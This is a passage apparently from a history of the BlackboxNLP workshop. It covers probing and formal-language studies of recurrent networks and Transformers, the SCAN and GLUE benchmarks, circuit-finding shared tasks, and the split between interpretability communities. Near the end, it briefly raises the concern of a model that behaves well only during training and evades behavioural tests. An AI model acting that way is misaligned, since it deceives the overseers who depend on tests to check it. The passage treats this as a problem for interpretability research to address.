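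This comparison has a flaw. Deleting "not" from a natural sentence usually makes it odder, even if the sentence doesn't contain "any". In sentences without "any", the original was more probable than the version without "not" in 92.7% of cases. So they also swapped "any" for "some". Once the negation was gone, the model preferred "any" in only about a fifth of the sentences. The surrounding words were the same for both, so the negation itself had been making "any" more probable.

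The effect faded as the distance between the negation and "any" grew. In almost half the examples, "any" came just two positions after the negation, so the training data probably contained few long-distance cases. Jumelet and Hupkes did not test people on the same sentences, and the effect might fade in human judgments too.

In 2019 Alex Warstadt and colleagues used five methods to test BERT, a Transformer, on the same question. They concluded that BERT did encode the relevant grammar, but that its apparent success varied widely with the method. A single behavioural score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model encodes the grammar being tested.

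### Basque

Most early tests of agreement used English and a few related languages. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg, 2018) used Basque, whose verbs can agree with three nouns at once. In Basque, the ergative case marks the subject of a verb that has an object. The absolutive marks the object, as well as the subject of a verb without an object, such as "sleep". The dative marks the indirect object.

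They hid a verb and trained an LSTM that reads in both directions to predict whether each of the three nouns was singular, plural or absent. Accuracy was 87.1% for the ergative and 93.8% for the absolutive, compared with more than 99% for ordinary English sentences in the 2016 study. The 98.0% for the dative overstates how well the network did, because most sentences have no dative and the network found only 54.9% of the datives present.

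To find the causes, they trained and tested again on simpler sentences:

| Accuracy (%) | Ergative | Absolutive |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 87.1 | 93.8 |
| One verb only | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| No word ending in "-ak" | 90.9 | 96.6 |
| One verb and no "-ak" | 92.6 | 97.2 |

The suffix "-ak" can mark either a singular ergative or a plural absolutive. Another cause, which remains even in the last row, is that Basque speakers often leave out the ergative noun. In 55% of sentences whose verb marks a plural ergative, no word has the matching suffix, so no reader could recover the noun's number from the grammar alone.

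Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reversed the task. They removed the case suffixes from the nouns and left the verbs, which carry the information needed to recover them. The network still struggled, with an F1 score (which reflects both misses and false alarms) of 78.2 for the plural ergative. It did better on nouns whose nearest verb was the right one, which suggests it was using the nearest verb as a shortcut. But they had trained the network for these tasks, so the results don't show what a Basque language model would learn from text alone.

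Later work supports their warning against generalizing from English. In 2025 Jaap Jumelet, Leonie Weissweiler and Arianna Bisazza published MultiBLiMP, which uses pairs of sentences to test agreement in 101 languages, and found that large language models still did worse in languages with little available text.

### Why artificial languages help

Even in a carefully chosen sentence, a network can sometimes get the answer from the meanings or frequencies of the words. In an artificial language, the experimenter writes the rules, decides which strings the network sees, and can generate longer strings to test whether the network has learned the rule. This makes a failure easier to interpret. But success shows only that an architecture can learn such a rule from clean examples, not that a model trained on ordinary text has learned a similar rule or would use it.

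Counting is the clearest example. An old theorem holds that RNNs can carry out any computation if they have unlimited numerical precision and time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, asked what RNNs can do with finite precision and one step per symbol. This was the counting study in Goldberg's keynote. Its simplest language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

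The answer depends on how a network updates its memory. For an LSTM's cell, the update is

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t.$$

The network computes each gate from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. The forget gate, for example, is $f_t=\sigma(W^f x_t+U^f h_{t-1}+b^f)$, where $\sigma$ maps numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The new material $\tilde c_t$ has the same form, but with $\tanh$ in place of $\sigma$, so it can be negative. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ have separate weights, so training can push both towards 1. The cell then keeps all of its old value and adds all of the new material. If $\tilde c_t$ is close to +1 for every a and −1 for every b, the update is $c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1$. Only the precision of the machine limits how large $c_t$ can grow.

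A GRU has no separate cell:

$$z_t=\sigma(W^z x_t+U^z h_{t-1}+b^z),\qquad r_t=\sigma(W^r x_t+U^r h_{t-1}+b^r),$$

$$\tilde h_t=\tanh\big(W^h x_t+U^h(r_t\odot h_{t-1})+b^h\big),\qquad h_t=z_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-z_t)\odot\tilde h_t.$$

Here one gate, $z_t$, controls both how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. It must be 1 to keep all of the old value and 0 to add all of the new one, so it cannot do both at once. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, so it stays within that range. With finite precision, the range contains only a limited number of values.

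For "aaabbb", the table compares the LSTM's counter with a GRU that keeps half its old state at each step and moves halfway towards +1 or −1:

| Symbol | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GRU state | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | −0.06 | −0.53 | −0.77 |

The LSTM's count returns to zero exactly when the numbers of a's and b's match. The LSTM also needs a second number to record that the b's have begun, so that it can reject "aabbab". The GRU's steps shrink as it nears its limit, and the b's don't undo the a's. Other settings can count over a short range, but not indefinitely.

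Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on strings with up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM stayed accurate up to 256 of each, and one of its dimensions rose and fell like a counter. The GRU began accepting strings with one b too many once they had more than 38 a's, well within its training range. The LSTM eventually failed because its gates were not quite at 1. If a cell adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, it stands at 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each, as if a b were missing.

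Transformers have no running state to use as a counter, but they can compare totals by averaging. If each a has the value +1 and each b has the value −1, the average over the string is zero when the totals match. But in a string of 1,000 symbols, one extra letter shifts the average by only about 0.001, so precision limits this method too. Theorists have since turned to what Transformers gain by writing out intermediate steps, as reasoning models do. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that enough such steps let a Transformer solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass. By 2026 a model can also get around the limits of a single pass by writing and running a program that counts.

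### Brackets and stacks

Counting is enough to check one kind of bracket, but with two kinds it misses errors such as "([)]", which has the right number of each but is badly nested. The standard solution is a stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket is compared with whatever is on top at that point. The problem is important because of a theorem by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, which shows that every context-free language can be built from brackets by filtering and relabelling. Linguists often use context-free languages to describe nested phrases.

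Two papers at the workshop trained LSTMs on such strings and reached opposite conclusions. In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) had LSTMs predict the type of a closing bracket in strings of 100 characters. With 50 hidden units, the error was 0.38%. But the number of units needed to keep the error below 5% grew exponentially with the distance between the matching brackets, whereas a stack needs at most 50 bits for these strings. When they withheld every second distance from training, a ten-unit network made on average 5.4 times as many errors on the withheld distances as on the others. It did much worse still on distances longer than any in training. They concluded that the network had learned a statistical approximation rather than the rule.

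Skachkova, Trost and colleagues (2018), in *Closing Brackets with Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that an LSTM chose the last bracket of a string correctly 99.98% of the time when there were four types of bracket. It stayed accurate on strings of well over 100 symbols.

The difference comes largely from the tests. Skachkova and colleagues drew training and test strings from the same distribution, with an average length of about eight symbols. They also measured accuracy only on the final bracket. Just one bracket is still open at that point, so a network could pass without a stack by counting the depth and remembering the type of the outermost bracket. The harder test gives better evidence about whether networks learn rules, and a later paper supports its result. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), LSTMs counted well but failed to recognize the language with two types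 of bracket.

This was more a failure to learn than a lack of capacity. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) proved that RNNs can handle brackets efficiently if the nesting depth has a fixed limit, as it does in practice in human sentences. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) points out that no RNN with finite precision can handle unlimited depth. Transformers can also learn bracket languages, according to *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023).

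One remedy was to give the network a stack. In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) studied a design in which a network, called the controller, pushes and pops vectors by degrees. Each vector has a strength between 0 and 1, and the controller reads vectors from the top until their strengths add up to 1. If the top vector has strength 0.6 and the next has 0.9, the controller receives 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. Because every operation is gradual, ordinary training methods work on this design.

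The group compared a simple linear controller, which has no memory of its own, with an LSTM. The table gives median accuracy on strings roughly twice as long as those in training:

| Task (accuracy, %) | Linear, with stack | LSTM, with stack | LSTM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 100.0 | 71.0 | 68.6 |
| Predicting closing brackets | 80.3 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| Choosing "has" or "have" | 68.8 | 88.8 | 88.2 |

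The linear controller learned to push all the symbols and then pop them, which solves reversal at any length. The LSTM gained almost nothing from its stack. Its own memory was good enough for most training strings, and Hao and colleagues argued that training improves such a partial solution step by step, whereas a stack helps only once the network uses it correctly. A network may not use a readable component it is given, so built-in structure may not make models easier to understand. Later designs made stacks more capable, and *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) proved that one of them can recognize every context-free language. However, the leading language models are Transformers without stacks.

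### Commands and actions

Someone who understands "walk", "jump" and "walk twice" also understands "jump twice". SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, tests whether networks combine words this way. It pairs 20,910 commands with the actions they call for. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. In the original experiments, networks did almost perfectly on randomly selected new commands, but they failed on commands that combined "jump" with other words when they had seen "jump" only by itself in training.

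That failure might have come from having too little evidence to learn a new word. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, ruled this out by using only words that the network had seen often. When they withheld only "jump around right" from training and kept similar commands such as "walk around right", an LSTM got 98.43% of the test commands right. When they withheld "around right" after every such verb, accuracy fell to 2.46%, although the network had seen "around left" and "right" many times. In further tests, they added examples of "around right" with one other verb. Accuracy rose gradually, reaching about 70% with 64 examples, whereas a learner that had worked out the rule would have improved abruptly.

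Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, argued that a good score on SCAN can also mislead, because a network can translate most commands piece by piece without keeping track of what it has already produced. When they cut the connection that feeds each output back into the network, a GRU's accuracy on commands with "turn left" rose from 59.1% to 90.8%. They therefore reversed the dataset to make NACS, in which the network is given actions and must produce a command for them. Four left turns could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so the network must remember which it has begun. On NACS, the same cut lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 16.9%.

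Ordinary sequence models were still failing SCAN's harder tests in 2020, according to *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020), and researchers built special architectures and training methods to pass them. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a large pretrained Transformer 14 worked examples that broke commands into parts, and it solved at least 99% of SCAN, including commands longer than any in the examples. The prompt supplied the idea of breaking commands up, whereas SCAN was meant to test whether networks could find it themselves. The result leaves open how a small network could learn such rules from limited data.

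### GLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), one of the workshop's extended abstracts, took the opposite approach to these narrow tests by averaging a model's scores on nine existing English datasets. Two tasks involve judging single sentences (whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive), three involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, and four involve inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another.

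The GLUE benchmark includes a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which experts wrote and labelled by phenomenon, such as double negation. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" doesn't imply "I have never seen a hummingbird". GLUE's creators meant this set for analysis and left it out of the benchmark's average score.

The average score rose very quickly. An LSTM-based system using ELMo scored 66.5, and the Transformers GPT and BERT reached 72.8 and 80.2. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance at 87.1, using non-experts who had read brief instructions and 20 examples per task. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported in *SuperGLUE* that the best model had reached 88.4 by early July 2019.

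On the diagnostic set, models still scored 0.42, where 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.80. The 0.80 came from six NLP researchers, so it is not comparable with the overall human score, which came from ordinary annotators. Even so, the gap shows how much an average can hide, because models had outscored ordinary annotators overall while performing near or below chance on some kinds of logic.

SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with a harder set of eight tasks, keeping two of GLUE's tasks and its diagnostic set. By early 2021, models had passed its human baseline too. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) questioned what this meant, because some of the human scores came from majority votes of five crowd workers on only 100 test items. By 2026, both benchmarks were far too easy to separate the leading models.

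## What followed, and the workshop's place in the history of interpretability

Alishahi and colleagues ended their 2019 report by naming three things the field needed. The first was an agreed way to evaluate methods of analysis, and several papers had only checked whether their results matched intuition. The second was more shared datasets and shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem, and the third was more neuroscientists.

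### A shared task on circuits

At its eighth edition, in 2025, the workshop held a shared task that used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues had published that year. The task had two tracks (BlackboxNLP, 2025).

In the circuit localization track, teams looked for the small part of a network, called a circuit, that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on one narrow task. Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". A team's method ranks the connections between the network's components by their importance to this prediction. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked connections, replaces the signals on the others with signals from a different sentence, and calculates

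$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every connection replaced. If $f$ is 1, the circuit shows the same preference as the whole network. $f$ can exceed 1 because some components push towards the wrong answer, and a circuit without them outperforms the network. MIB therefore has two scores, both added up over circuits of different sizes. One rewards a high $f$, and the other penalizes any distance from 1. The second is the better test of an explanation, which should account for a model's mistakes too.

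In the causal variable track, teams looked for where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark tests a proposed location by copying that part of the hidden state from the model's run on one question into its run on another and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

Every ranked entry had to cover the "Mary" task on both GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5, and multiple-choice questions on Qwen 2.5. The organizers and MIB's creators judged entries on novelty as well as effectiveness. The proceedings, BlackboxNLP (2025), contain papers from three teams, all about circuits. Dana Arad and colleagues, who wrote up the findings, reported clear gains in circuit localization, partly from combining several existing methods, and also gains in the other track, which attracted only one team.

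The field now has the kind of shared task that the 2018 organizers wanted, though few teams entered it. A high score shows that a circuit is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on the test sentences, but not that it is the only circuit that can. The two redundant units in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* posed the same problem.

### Checking published results

Alishahi and colleagues called evaluation a major challenge in 2019, and researchers still don't agree on how to evaluate interpretability methods. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argues for standardized evaluation and proposes a framework with five dimensions.

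The workshop's organizers tried something more modest in 2026, a Reproducibility Challenge. BlackboxNLP (2026) invited participants to take a published result and do one or more of the following:

- compare it with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones;
- remove parts of the method to find out which ones produce the result;
- repeat the work on other models or tasks;
- measure success differently, for example by asking whether people find the method useful.

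The organizers gave negative results a special track in BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026), with papers of up to six pages, because checks of this kind are usually too narrow to publish easily. They also encouraged authors to use random baselines and report effect sizes. Zhang and Bowman had compared their probes with an untrained network on their own initiative in 2018, and the organizers were now asking for that kind of control as standard practice.

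The hope for more neuroscientists has had the least effect. The calls for papers still list neuroscience as a source of methods, but none of the 54 full papers and extended abstracts in the 2025 programme mentions the brain in its title. Research comparing networks with brains has continued elsewhere. In 2019, for example, Mariya Toneva and the 2018 keynote speaker Leila Wehbe published a study of BERT and brain recordings at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

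### Nine editions

According to BlackboxNLP (2026), the workshop has taken place alongside EMNLP every year except 2019, when it was held with the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The 2025 edition was in Suzhou, and the organizers scheduled the ninth for 28 October 2026 in Budapest.

Yonatan Belinkov, now at the Technion in Israel, has provided the most continuity. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, call him a founder of the workshop, but he was on the programme committee in 2018 and joined the organizers in 2019. By 2025 he was one of seven organizers, and none of the original three remained.

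The workshop has grown less than the field. It received 99 submissions in 2025, compared with about 75 in 2018. It accepted almost the same number as in 2018: 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three shared-task papers. The acceptance rate fell from about three quarters to just under 60%.

Much of the 2018 agenda remains in the 2026 call for papers, including work on decoding information from internal representations, on formal languages, and on architectures that are easier to interpret. Newer topics include memorization, the reasoning of large language models, and steering, which means changing a model's internal states to alter its output. The 2025 list of topics began with mechanistic interpretability.

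In 2020 ACL added an "Interpretability and Analysis" track to its main programme. Two years earlier, Goldberg had told the workshop's audience how the leading NLP venues had rejected such work.

### Two communities

Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out the first workshop. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this is a mistake. They say mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where its goals were new, and then moved to language without engaging researchers there who were already pursuing similar goals. Both have a stake in the question, since Saphra presented work at the 2018 workshop and both helped organize the 2022 edition.

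"Mechanistic?", by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, distinguishes four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". In its narrow technical sense, the term covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and in its broad technical sense, any study of a network's internals. People also use it socially, for the work of a particular community or for interpretability research in general. Much of the confusion comes from switching between the technical and social senses.

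Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in March 2020 in a series of articles on vision networks. At the time, most interpretability research in computer vision produced saliency maps, which other researchers had begun to doubt. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has confirmed several times that he meant the term to distinguish his study of circuits from saliency work. So he was not claiming novelty over research on language, which he was not yet studying.

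After moving to the AI company Anthropic, Olah and several colleagues turned to language models. In 2021 they defined their aim as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", and compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. This was more ambitious than most of the work at the first workshop, because it meant explaining how each step of a computation produces the next rather than testing, as a probe does, whether one property is present in one state.

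Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, offered a different defence in a popular 2022 guide. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture, "research taste" and standards of evidence, though he did not define it strictly. The two groups may well differ in these ways, but they are not a reliable way to classify papers. Nanda credited activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another input, to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. He classed the technique as mechanistic but the paper as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

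The communities also published in different places. Many newcomers worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums or at invitation-only meetings. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous advances. NLP researchers were often unaware of this work, so the neglect was partly mutual. When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, several NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Belinkov wrote that one paper left out about five years of relevant work.

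In 2023 the workshop invited researchers from the newer community to a panel on the divide. Nanda conceded that they were increasingly present at general machine learning conferences but not at specialized NLP venues. One obstacle was ACL's policy on preprints, which has since changed.

### What carried over and what was new

Complaints on social media show that people were annoyed, but the case for continuity depends on the methods. Probing and intervention allow a direct comparison, because Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg used both in a paper published at the 2023 workshop.

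Nanda and colleagues studied a small Transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In earlier work, linear probes had failed to recover the board from the model's hidden states when the discs were labelled "black" and "white". Nanda's team relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked very well. When the team shifted a hidden state along a probe's direction so that a disc changed sides, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

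The workshop's best paper of 2018 had followed the same plan with an LSTM. The Othello study used a newer architecture and simpler edits. It also showed that a linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even when the model represents the information in a simple form.

The logit lens, a popular tool in the newer community, is also close to a probe. A Transformer passes its hidden state through many layers, and only after the last layer does a fixed matrix $W$ turn the state into scores for possible next words. The logit lens applies that matrix early, to the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

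$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell).$$

The logit lens gives a rough guess at the next word from halfway through the computation. It uses no trained classifier, so the objection that the probe has memorized the answers does not apply. The older doubt about whether the model uses the information remains, because a word can be readable at layer 10 even if later layers ignore it. Critics have faulted the logit lens for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation.

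Sparse representations have a longer history still. A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$, where the first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the state and the second penalizes large or numerous features. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one idea, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones.

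At the first workshop, Ben Peters and colleagues proposed sparse computation inside a network to show which parts of the input the network used, and Valentin Trifonov and colleagues made sentence vectors sparse so that people could read them. Earlier that year, Anant Subramanian and colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. The main advance since the workshop has been scale. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, at every point in a text and without labels.

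The features of a sparse autoencoder can change with the random seed, as could the sentence trees that networks learned without labels in 2018. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failures. Features that nobody defined in advance may look meaningful and still depend on chance.

Researchers in the newer community have also been particularly interested in how abilities develop during training. Saphra and Adam Lopez had studied this for the first workshop. They trained separate networks to label parts of speech, meanings and topics, and measured how strongly a language model's activations correlated with each network's as training went on. Information about parts of speech appeared before information about meaning or topic.

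The clearest novelty is the circuit. Induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, explain how a Transformer can continue "ABABA" with "B". This takes two attention heads working together, each one of several attention mechanisms that run side by side in a layer. The first, in an early layer, adds to each symbol's vector a record of the symbol before it. The second, in a later layer, starts from the final "A", finds positions whose record contains "A", and copies the "B" there into the prediction.

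Earlier studies had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that explaining how two heads work together went further. The closest work at the first workshop was Goldberg's method for extracting automata, but an automaton, unlike a circuit, doesn't identify which parts of the network perform the computation. The argument for continuity is therefore strong for probes, interventions and sparse representations, but weaker for circuits.

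### Interpretability in late 2026

The two communities now overlap a good deal. A talk at the 2025 workshop presented Circuit-Tracer, a software library for finding circuits. Two of its four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, had worked on circuits at Anthropic. Saphra herself co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues, which treats much of the older research as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability.

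That survey's main question is whether understanding models makes them safer. Barez and colleagues are not sure that present methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only during training. They contrast "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, with a "pragmatic" kind that focuses on particular safety tasks.

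Their survey also covers newer tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. BlackboxNLP called one kind, the activation oracle, difficult to use in practice when it announced the Reproducibility Challenge, citing a 2026 post by Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda.

Such a translator is often a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, which makes it a very large probe. Using what it has learned about language, it may produce a plausible answer from traces of the input text without detecting anything about the computation, so fluency is no evidence that an answer describes the computation. To check, researchers can compare the translator's answers with those it gives for an untrained network, or change the hidden state and see whether the other model's behaviour changes as the translation implies.
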